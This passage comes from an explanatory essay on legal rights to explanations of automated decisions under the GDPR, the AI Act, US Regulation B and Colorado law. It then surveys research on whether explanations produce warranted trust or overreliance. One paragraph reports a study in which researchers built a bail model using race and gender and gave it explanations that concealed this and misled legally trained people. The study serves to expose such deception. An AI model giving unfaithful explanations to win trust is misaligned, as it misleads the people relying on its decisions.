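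- the personal data the company had processed for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information was accurate.

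With an equivalent list, the refused loan applicant could redo the sum and get 53. The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check for CK. She had been told that her credit standing was very good, but the actual profile had led the company to regard her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court pointed out that a right of access would be worthless if companies could answer with incorrect information.

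### What the Court accepted as an explanation

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much the GDPR required. In February 2025, more than five years after CK's first victory, the Court of Justice ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced. The court reasoned from the purpose of the right, since people who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't properly respond to it or contest it. The ruling is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued.

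The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly enough for the person to understand which of their data the organisation used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that complex operations do not relieve an organisation of its duty to explain, so a bank can't refuse an explanation on the grounds that it uses a neural network.

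The bank's letter, which contains only a formula and a status code, would therefore fail. But the Court did not forbid formulas, so a bank could send an applicant a plain explanation and attach the full calculation for anyone who wants to check it. For a simple scorecard, this would probably be the best response.

For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. The bank might satisfy the requirement by telling the applicant that €350 more in monthly income would have secured the loan. But the applicant would not learn from this that one of the two missed payments belonged to someone else, as discussed under contestation.

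The Court dealt with incorrect data separately. People can check their data under the general right of access in Article 15, not under the right to information about the logic. An applicant who suspects an error should therefore ask for both the explanation and the data.

CK needed two remedies for her contradictory results. If the company had not given her the profile it had actually prepared for the phone operator, she could obtain it through her right of access. The company also had to explain the procedure and principles behind that profile. Explaining the "equal weighting" version would not meet this duty if the operator had relied on a different one. Because the Court's test includes the word "actually", the explanation is legally required to be faithful to the profile used, but the affected person can rarely verify that it is. The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a general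 minimum.

Supervisory authorities are better placed to check, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets them obtain all the personal data and other information they need for their tasks. An authority could compare the bank's letter with its formula. For a complex model, it would also need to decide which test of faithfulness to apply, and the judgment contains no guidance on that choice.

### Trade secrets

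EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people in the field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights in a credit model might well qualify. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion for trade secrets. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data must submit the protected information to the supervisory authority or court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Protecting secrets can limit the answer, but it does not allow the organisation to withhold all information.

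This takes the decision about secrecy away from the organisation that benefits from it. It also lets an authority examine a formula that the affected person never sees. But weighing each case individually causes delay, and a person refused a €10 contract may reasonably give up before a decision is made.

The conflict is smaller than companies sometimes claim. A concise explanation doesn't normally require the full formula, so the bank could explain the role of the missed payments without publishing its weights. The expert's list of other people's scores posed a more serious problem, because it could disclose their personal data and help competitors reconstruct the model.

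### Whether Article 22 has changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which did not rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act still leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from specified exceptions.

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in a separate bill in November 2025. The new wording would list the conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, replacing people's right not to be subject to them. An organisation could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, so the Court's main reason for requiring an explanation would remain.

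The UK has already replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make fully automated decisions in more circumstances, but they must still inform people and let them challenge the result.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

If a bank employee genuinely reviews each application before refusing it, the decision is not based solely on automated processing, and the applicant may have no claim under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions of this kind. It applies to decisions that a deployer, the organisation using the system (here, the bank), takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

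Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used for credit scoring, recruitment and eligibility for public benefits, and it excludes the critical infrastructure systems on that list. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

A person who meets these conditions can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's "main elements". Explaining the system's role could be especially useful where people and software both take part. For example, the bank might have to say whether its employee treated 53 points as final or reconsidered the whole application.

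The phrase "main elements" is less clear. It could mean the main factors in the score, the bank's reasons for refusing, or both. Because it refers to the decision and not just the output, the bank should at least include any reason its employee added.

Some hand-built scorecards may also fall outside Article 86 because they do not count as AI systems under the Act, whereas the GDPR applies whatever technology the bank uses. The Article 86 right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it, so it mainly fills gaps left by the GDPR and more specialised laws.

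One such law, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, applies to ordinary loans. It covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing, even if a human makes the final decision. Member states must give consumers the right to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the automated processing, and the right to ask the lender to review the assessment. They were due to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. A refused borrower may therefore need Article 86 less than a rejected job applicant does.

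### When Article 86 applies

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It delayed many duties for high-risk systems. Those for the systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

It is less clear whether the delay covers the right to an explanation. The postponed duties are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86, which grants this right, is in Chapter IX. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. On a literal reading, people have had this right since that date.

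A decision-maker could object that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so no system in Annex III is legally high-risk until December 2027 and Article 86 does not yet cover any system. The literal reading seems somewhat stronger because lawmakers left Article 86 off the list of exceptions and the article refers directly to Annex III to identify the systems it covers. Until a court settles the question, an organisation that refuses explanations because the right has supposedly not taken effect runs a legal risk.

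### Principal reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and in 1976 Congress amended it to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. After a refusal, the lender must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this duty applies whether software or a loan officer makes the decision.

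The lender must state the principal reasons for its decision. It can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or the pass mark, so "you scored 53 and needed 60" would not be enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is not obvious, such as the age of a car.

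For scoring systems, the commentary lets a lender give as reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. As the scorecard calculation showed, the two named comparisons can put different reasons first, so a lender can lawfully choose which explanation the applicant gets.

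The commentary also covers decisions that combine a score with an employee's review. If an applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes but an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the employee's review. If the score falls in an intermediate band and an employee refuses the application after further review, the reasons must come from both stages. When a single fact such as bankruptcy triggers automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

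These rules require the lender to state what actually caused the refusal, but in very little detail. A lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short, and it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The applicant with a namesake's missed payment might learn only that the problem was "delinquent credit obligations", which is vague but directs them to the right part of their credit file.

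Under another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses credit because of information from a credit bureau must name the bureau. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of the file and can dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. It must still give the reasons required by Regulation B, because it may have refused the loan for reasons other than those factors.

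### What the withdrawn guidance changed

The commentary's methods for choosing reasons rely on each factor having its own points, which is not true of boosted ensembles or neural networks. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model was no defence. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders could not just tick the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample form, and that unusual kinds of data might call for more detailed reasons.

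In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including both circulars. Lenders and applicants lost an official interpretation of how the rules apply to complex models, and the withdrawal suggested that the agency would enforce that interpretation less actively.

The withdrawal did not change the binding rules. Regulation B contains no exception for models that are hard to explain, and a lender can't accurately state its principal reasons if it can't identify them. The warning about the sample form also appears in an appendix to the regulation, under which ticking the closest factor does not satisfy the requirement if the lender used a different one. The withdrawal removed mostly the CFPB's emphasis and some of its detail, particularly on how specific a lender has to be about data such as a customer's shopping habits.

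In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that removed liability under Regulation B for neutral criteria that disproportionately exclude a protected group, but left the duty to state reasons in place. An applicant can still learn that how long they had lived at their current address counted against them. But it may now be harder to base a discrimination claim on that reason, even with figures showing that the criterion excludes one group much more often than another.

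Regulation B also applies only to credit, so it would not have helped Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for jobs after personality tests.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect.

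The law applies when the output of automated decision-making technology "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or recommending a result. The law can apply even if a human makes the final decision. The definition covers any technology that computes a score from personal data to assist a decision about someone, so the invented scorecard would probably qualify whether or not it counts as AI. The statute excludes calculators, as well as spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning.

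Before using the technology in a decision, an organisation has to give notice, which it can do by posting a prominent public statement. If the decision goes against the person, it has 30 days to provide:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it
- a simple way to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used
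- an explanation of the person's rights to correct data and seek human review

The statute itself does not mention reasons, so an employer could describe an automated test's role in its decision without saying why the applicant did badly. Legislators left the detailed content of the notice to the state attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), filed in August, would require much more. The organisation would have to state the principal reasons for its decision specifically and accurately. If one reason was a score, the notice would have to include the score and identify the personal data behind it. If the system had inferred something about the person, such as their socioeconomic status, the notice would have to disclose that inference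 and the data it came from.

Under the draft, an organisation that cannot explain how the technology influenced the decision would also be out of compliance. This would restore at state level the principle in the CFPB's withdrawn circular and extend it to jobs and housing. Under these rules, an employer that rejected someone like Behm because of a test score would have to tell him the score and the personal data behind it.

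The draft still requires little detail for a reason to count as specific. A statement that the outcome was based on the applicant's credit score and length of employment would be enough. A reader might guess that both were too low, but would not learn what the organisation had recorded or how much each one mattered.

Colorado adds less for refused loans. Under the August draft, a lender that sends the federal notice within 30 days of its decision would only have to add the instructions for requesting more information and the explanation of rights under Colorado law. The applicant would therefore receive the reasons required by Regulation B.

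### Correction and human review in Colorado

A person can ask how to obtain and correct inaccurate personal data used in the decision. The right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. The loan applicant could correct the number of missed payments but could not use this right to have the bank change the score from 53 to 63.

To get a new decision, they would also have to ask for human review. The Colorado General Assembly defines the reviewer as someone who has authority to change the decision, has had training, considers the relevant evidence and does not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind that output. This standard is demanding for a complex model, because a list of Shapley values may not give the reviewer that understanding. But organisations have to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable",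 and the statute does not define that phrase.

The statute protects trade secrets more than EU law does. An organisation may withhold them as long as it tells the person that it has withheld something. It doesn't have to submit the secret to a court or regulator first, so the person may be unable to check whether the secrecy claim is justified.

The law has extensive exemptions. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Hospitals and other health organisations covered by federal privacy law are exempt from most of the law's duties, except in employment decisions. They must still give patients a general notice that they use such technology, and more information if it helps decide who gets financial assistance. The definition of a covered decision also excludes fraud prevention.

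Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the duties to notify people, correct data and offer review. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed, unless the organisation acted knowingly or repeatedly. The law gives individuals no new right to sue, whereas a borrower can sue a lender under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for failing to give reasons. The Colorado law set aside $46,190 for the Department of Law in its first budget year, assuming the department would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little extra capacity, the department is unlikely to investigate many individual refusals.

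### The argument over Colorado's rules

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made from that date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set 26 October 2026 as the date for comments on the draft rules, unless the public hearing ran longer. The department circulated a revised draft on 6 October.

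Businesses and consumer groups both criticised the draft rules. Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. One of its complaints is about the presumption that an output influenced a decision if the output was about the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that this would cover a reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software. That is true, but the organisation could rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, which no other party is likely to have.

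The Chamber also opposes naming every source of personal data and wants organisations to disclose only categories, such as "consumer reporting agencies". Tracing data through several suppliers may be difficult, but the category is nearly useless to someone whose file wrongly includes a namesake's missed payment, because they need to know which bureau to contact. Crenshaw proposes a compromise of naming only the direct supplier of the data, which would be enough in that case.

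A third objection is that disclosing scores could help people reverse-engineer a model. An applicant can learn little about the model from one score, but many applicants could pool theirs.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that many of them would let organisations continue to avoid responsibility. Early enforcement may also be light. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt.

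California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover only businesses above certain thresholds, and only when a system makes significant decisions without human involvement. The rules don't apply to a system if a human reviewer can interpret its output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Within that narrower scope, people can learn more, because they can ask how the system processed their information, including its parameters and output, and how the business used the output. With some exceptions, the business must also offer either an alternative to the automated process or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

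### What people can learn under each law

The laws differ in which decisions they cover as much as in what they require organisations to disclose.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the affected person can learn | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing, including some credit scores | Their personal data, and the procedure and principles actually applied to them | A court or authority may restrict access to trade secrets and other people's data |
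| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on output from most high-risk systems in Annex III, including decisions with human involvement | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Starting date disputed, and it applies only where other EU law gives no such right |
| Regulation B | Refusals of credit and similar decisions, by people or software | The specific principal reasons | No need to say how or why a factor counted against them |
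| Colorado's statute | Decisions in seven fields that automated output materially influences | The decision, the technology's role and, on request, details of the system and data | Reasons depend on the final rules, organisations can withhold trade secrets, and individuals cannot sue under it |
| California's rules | Significant decisions without human involvement | How the system processed their information, its output and how the business used it | Smaller businesses are exempt |

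A borrower refused a loan in Denver could be entitled to reasons even if a loan officer made the decision without software. A borrower in Vienna could be entitled to a fuller explanation of an automated refusal, but different law might apply if an employee reviewed the application. The American approach is simpler for applicants because they don't need to find out how the bank made its decision to know which rights they have.

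None of these provisions clearly requires the bank to justify its scorecard to the applicant. The bank might have to disclose that time at the current address lowered the score, but not to show that people who have recently moved default more often. Regulation B's commentary expressly allows a lender to give a factor without explaining why it matters. The EU requirement to explain the "principles actually applied" could be read more broadly, but the Court tied it to how the company had used CK's data, not to whether that use was reasonable. Canada's federal rules on automated decisions vary the depth of the explanation with the stakes. These provisions do little of this once a decision is covered, so CK's €10 phone contract and a large mortgage would fall under the same test.

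## Whether explanations lead to warranted trust

A bank can meet every legal duty to explain a refusal and still persuade the applicant to accept a wrong decision. Organisations often hope that explanations will make people trust their systems, but extra trust is useful only if the system deserves it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See describe trust as the attitude that someone or something will help you achieve your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. Trustworthiness is a quality of the person or thing itself. A bank with an accurate scorecard, correct records and staff who fix mistakes is trustworthy in those respects, even if all its customers suspect it of cheating them.

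Warranted trust rises and falls with a system's reliability. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) propose testing for it causally, by making the system less trustworthy and seeing whether people trust it less. An applicant who trusts an accurate scorecard only because the bank writes courteous letters would trust an inaccurate one just as much, so the trust is unwarranted even though the scorecard is accurate.

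Trust also differs from reliance, which means following or accepting a system's output. A loan officer may distrust a score but follow it because overruling it means extra paperwork. An applicant may think a refusal is unfair but not appeal because appealing takes months. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing whether people follow advice, and one can rise while the other falls.

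### Perceived fairness and willingness to appeal

In November 2026, University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin publicised an experiment on how losing parties react to AI-assisted court rulings. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine receiving an unfavourable ruling that a court had made with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, a second learned how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and a third received no explanation. The press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

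| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The study appears to be *Explanation matters*, a paper that Professor Brian Barry of Trinity College Dublin lists as a 2025 contribution to a workshop for a journal's special issue.

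These are sizeable shifts for a few sentences of text. Belief that the process was reliable rose from clear doubt to just above the midpoint of 4, but emotional confidence stayed below the midpoint and the average participant still leaned towards appealing.

A general explanation of how the AI worked reduced people's intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of their own case. This should worry anyone who wants appeals to catch mistakes, because a court could send the same general explanation to every losing party, and none of them could learn from it whether their own ruling was wrong.

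Participants who received an explanation felt more respected by the court, and the researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the explanations' effect on trust to this feeling. That fits the argument that organisations owe people explanations as a matter of respect. But the explanations changed several impressions at once, so the percentages don't prove that respect caused the trust. A court could also show respect in other ways, such as letting people speak to someone about their case.

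Other experiments suggest that people's reactions depend heavily on whether they got what they wanted. Esch, Fares and colleagues, in *AI-Based Decision Making*, told 329 participants that either a lecturer or an AI system had allocated their university course topics. The allocation process was identical. Participants' views of the decision depended on whether they got a favourable topic, not on who had supposedly made it. The Dublin experiment had the strength of holding the outcome constant by giving everyone bad news, but its results may not apply to people who get good news.

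People's willingness to keep dealing with a system is also a poor sign that the system is fair, since refused loan applicants may reapply because they still need a loan. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), participants could apply for loans repeatedly and work on their qualifications between applications. On average, they were equally willing to continue whether or not the model treated groups fairly.

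Most of this research records opinions about imagined decisions. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, lists studies of hiring, lending and management that measured fairness with a few questions, or in one case a single question put to 321 people. Evidence from real cases is much scarcer. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases went through them. Evaluations had mostly asked the staff who operated the tools about time saved and their satisfaction.

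### When fewer appeals is a good result

Courts might welcome fewer appeals because appeals are slow and expensive, and a person with a hopeless case may be better off not appealing. However, the Dublin participants couldn't tell whether their imaginary ruling was right, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations discouraged the appeals that weren't worth bringing.

Suppose a court issues 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong. The figures below are invented.

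| | Appeals against the 900 correct rulings | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Reassuring explanation | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| Informative explanation | 360 | 90 | 450 |

The reassuring explanation and the informative one both cut appeals by a quarter. The reassuring one discourages people equally whether their cases are weak or strong, so 15 more people accept a wrong ruling. The informative one shows people with weak cases why they lost and helps people with strong cases find the mistake. A court that counted only appeals would miss this difference.

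An experiment can distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust if it includes wrong decisions and records who challenges them, as the FCA's credit experiment did. Courts could also track what share of appeals succeed. If an explanation leads people to drop weak appeals and keep strong ones, that share should rise, although it would not account for people who wrongly gave up.

### Empty and misleading explanations

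People sometimes respond to a reason even when it is empty. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason and 94% if told the person was in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone in the queue. When the person had 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than none, but claiming to be in a rush still helped.

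Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test with a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people received its recommendations with no explanation, a real one or one that conveyed no information. They trusted the app about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. The sample was small, and the choice of a meal matters less than the outcome of a court case. The photocopier result suggests people may read explanations more critically when more is at stake.

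A false explanation can be dangerous because it gives people a specific reason to trust a model. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then produced explanations that closely matched its outputs without mentioning either. People with legal training became much more willing to trust the model after seeing these explanations. The explanations could match the outputs by using correlated features. For example, a rule based on where someone lives can reproduce many decisions that depend on race.

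### How an experiment can detect warranted trust

An experiment on warranted trust has to vary whether the system is right as well as what people learn about it. Suppose loan officers receive advice from an AI system and can follow or reject it. Let c be the share of cases in which the advice is right, a the share of right advice that officers follow, and b the share of wrong advice they follow. If rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision, then:

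share of correct decisions = c × a + (1 − c) × (1 − b)

The gap between a and b shows how well officers tell right advice from wrong. In this invented example, a persuasive explanation makes them follow all advice more often, while an informative one helps them tell the difference.

| | Right advice followed (a) | Wrong advice followed (b) | Correct decisions if 80% of advice is right | Correct decisions if 50% of advice is right |
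|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 68% | 65% |
| Persuasive explanation | 85% | 55% | 77% | 65% |
| Informative explanation | 85% | 25% | 83% | 80% |

When the system is right 80% of the time, the persuasive explanation raises the officers' accuracy by nine points, but only because they accept more recommendations, both correct and incorrect. Their acceptance rate is 30 points higher for correct recommendations than for incorrect ones, with or without the explanation. If the system were right half the time, the same explanation would not improve their accuracy.

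More compliance from staff can still reduce a bank's mistakes if the system predicts defaults better than they do. But the law requires human review largely so that someone catches the system's errors, and compliant reviewers catch fewer of them.

A thorough experiment would also compare faithful explanations with empty and false ones, because comparing them only with no explanation can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of receiving any reason at all. It would give some participants a generally reliable system and others an unreliable one, to see whether trust follows reliability over time. It would record what participants do as well as what they report feeling.

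### Professionals and other people who use AI advice

In the 2021 paper *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its estimates. Those who saw a simple model's weights were better at predicting its estimates. However, they were no better at following the model when that would have helped them, and they were worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual flats, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted participants from the flat's unusual features.

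The other study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, used tasks on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. These included judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions from a law school entrance test. People working with the system did better than either alone. Explanations did not improve accuracy further, because they made participants more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

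Meta-analyses have found similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites one by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), which found that explanations based on features or rules often did not improve decisions beyond what the AI's predictions alone achieved. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and that explanations made no significant difference.

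Most of those experiments came before language models could write a tailored argument for any answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested such arguments at several levels of persuasiveness. The arguments made people rely more on the predictions without meaningfully improving average accuracy. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. People also took longer to decide, and their decision times varied more, which matters to a bank whose reviewers have a quota.

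*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers from a language model. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A bank that edits every explanation to read smoothly may therefore remove contradictions, which are one of the few signs of trouble that reviewers can see.

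*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Participants received either one overall recommendation or a separate one for each kind of data. Adding plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice or overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points with the single recommendation and 3.8 with separate ones. Splitting up the recommendation reduced how often people overrode wrong advice, but adding explanations did not measurably do so.

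This result is better than the usual pattern, but it doesn't establish that explanations made anyone better at telling right advice from wrong. The explanations had no measurably different effect on how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice. Part of the gain could come from people following a mostly accurate system more often, as with the persuasive explanation in the invented example.

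### Doctors and judges

Professionals might do better than online volunteers because they know the subject. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this on 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, using written cases that included a chest X-ray. Sometimes they had help from a reasonably accurate model, and sometimes from one the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations were heat maps laid over the X-ray.

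| Help from AI | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, which could be due to chance. So clinicians who could see which areas the model relied on still mostly failed to notice that it was misleading them. The study would have reported only the gains if it had not included a biased model.

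*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice in a study of 220 radiologists and other doctors. One highlighted the relevant area of the patient's X-ray, and the other showed similar X-rays from past cases. When the advice was right, doctors were correct 92.8% of the time with highlighting and 85.3% with past cases. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with highlighting and 26.1% with past cases. Highlighting also led doctors to agree with the advice more quickly. Quick agreement is efficient if the advice is nearly always right, but a hospital would need to know how often the advice is right before choosing highlighting for its speed.

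In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues studied 86 intensive care doctors choosing drug doses. The AI's recommendations influenced the doses, but adding an explanation had no further effect. The doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations also did not match how much their prescriptions changed.

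All three studies used simulated cases, and people can behave quite differently at work. In a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) randomly varied whether a judge received a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. The score had little overall effect on the decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision-making, finds that decision aids have had modest or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

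Laboratory participants tend to follow AI too readily, while judges in real courts seem to barely use it. Judges see more of the case than a score contains and have reputations to protect. The Wisconsin experiment varied whether judges saw a score, not how well it was explained, so we can't tell from it whether a better explanation would have helped them use the score well. It does suggest that warnings about blind compliance should be checked before they are applied to a particular workplace, since they are based mostly on studies of people with nothing at stake.

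### When explanations help people judge AI advice

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from tasks where an explanation makes the answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find the way out of a maze, and an AI system suggested an exit. Tracing the route by hand is tedious in a large maze, so people tended to accept the suggestion. When the system also highlighted its proposed route, participants could see whether it ran through a wall, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. In easy mazes the explanation made little difference, because people could check the answer without it.

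Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain from being right. Raising the reward for a correct answer also reduced overreliance. This tradeoff helps account for the many disappointing results elsewhere. A heat map on an X-ray shows where to look, but the doctor still has to make the diagnosis, and a list of Shapley values gives a loan officer nothing to check against the facts. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly argues that explanations improve joint performance only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer.

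The form of an explanation also affects whether people notice errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier work in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI system was wrong. Misleading pictures were often more persuasive than errors in text, and a wrong picture combined with wrong text doubly misled people. When picture and text conflicted, people were more likely to question the answer. People who lacked the expertise to judge an answer for themselves were more likely to accept it.

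Some faults don't show up in a single case, however well someone explains it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested how non-experts decided invented parole cases without AI, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the system's overall bias. The cases covered every combination of sex, ethnicity, a marker for reoffending and the recommendation, so the researchers could see whether sex or ethnicity alone changed a decision. The chart made participants' decisions fairer. It gave them information that no explanation of one prisoner's case could contain. However, fairer decisions are not necessarily more accurate, and real parole boards have much longer files.

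Explanations that highlight the wrong features can also change how much people rely on an AI system without improving their judgement. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to review an AI system's guesses about someone's occupation from a short biography. When explanations highlighted gendered words, participants thought the system was less fair and overrode it more often, but they did not get better at telling its right guesses from its wrong ones. A reviewer who sees a gendered word highlighted has a reason to distrust the system but may still not know the person's occupation.

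*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of changing when people see an AI's advice: participants had to give their own answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation next to the advice. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so if a bank lets its staff vote on the software, they may choose a version they like but catch fewer of the AI's mistakes with it.

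In the invented loan example, a reviewer would have to study thousands of past borrowers to check whether 20 points is the right deduction for missed payments. Checking whether both missed payments belong to this applicant would take minutes if the explanation listed each one with its date, account number and the name on the account. The bank could test whether its reviewers make this check by planting a missed payment by someone with the applicant's name in a few test files and counting how many they catch.

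## What happened when people demanded an account

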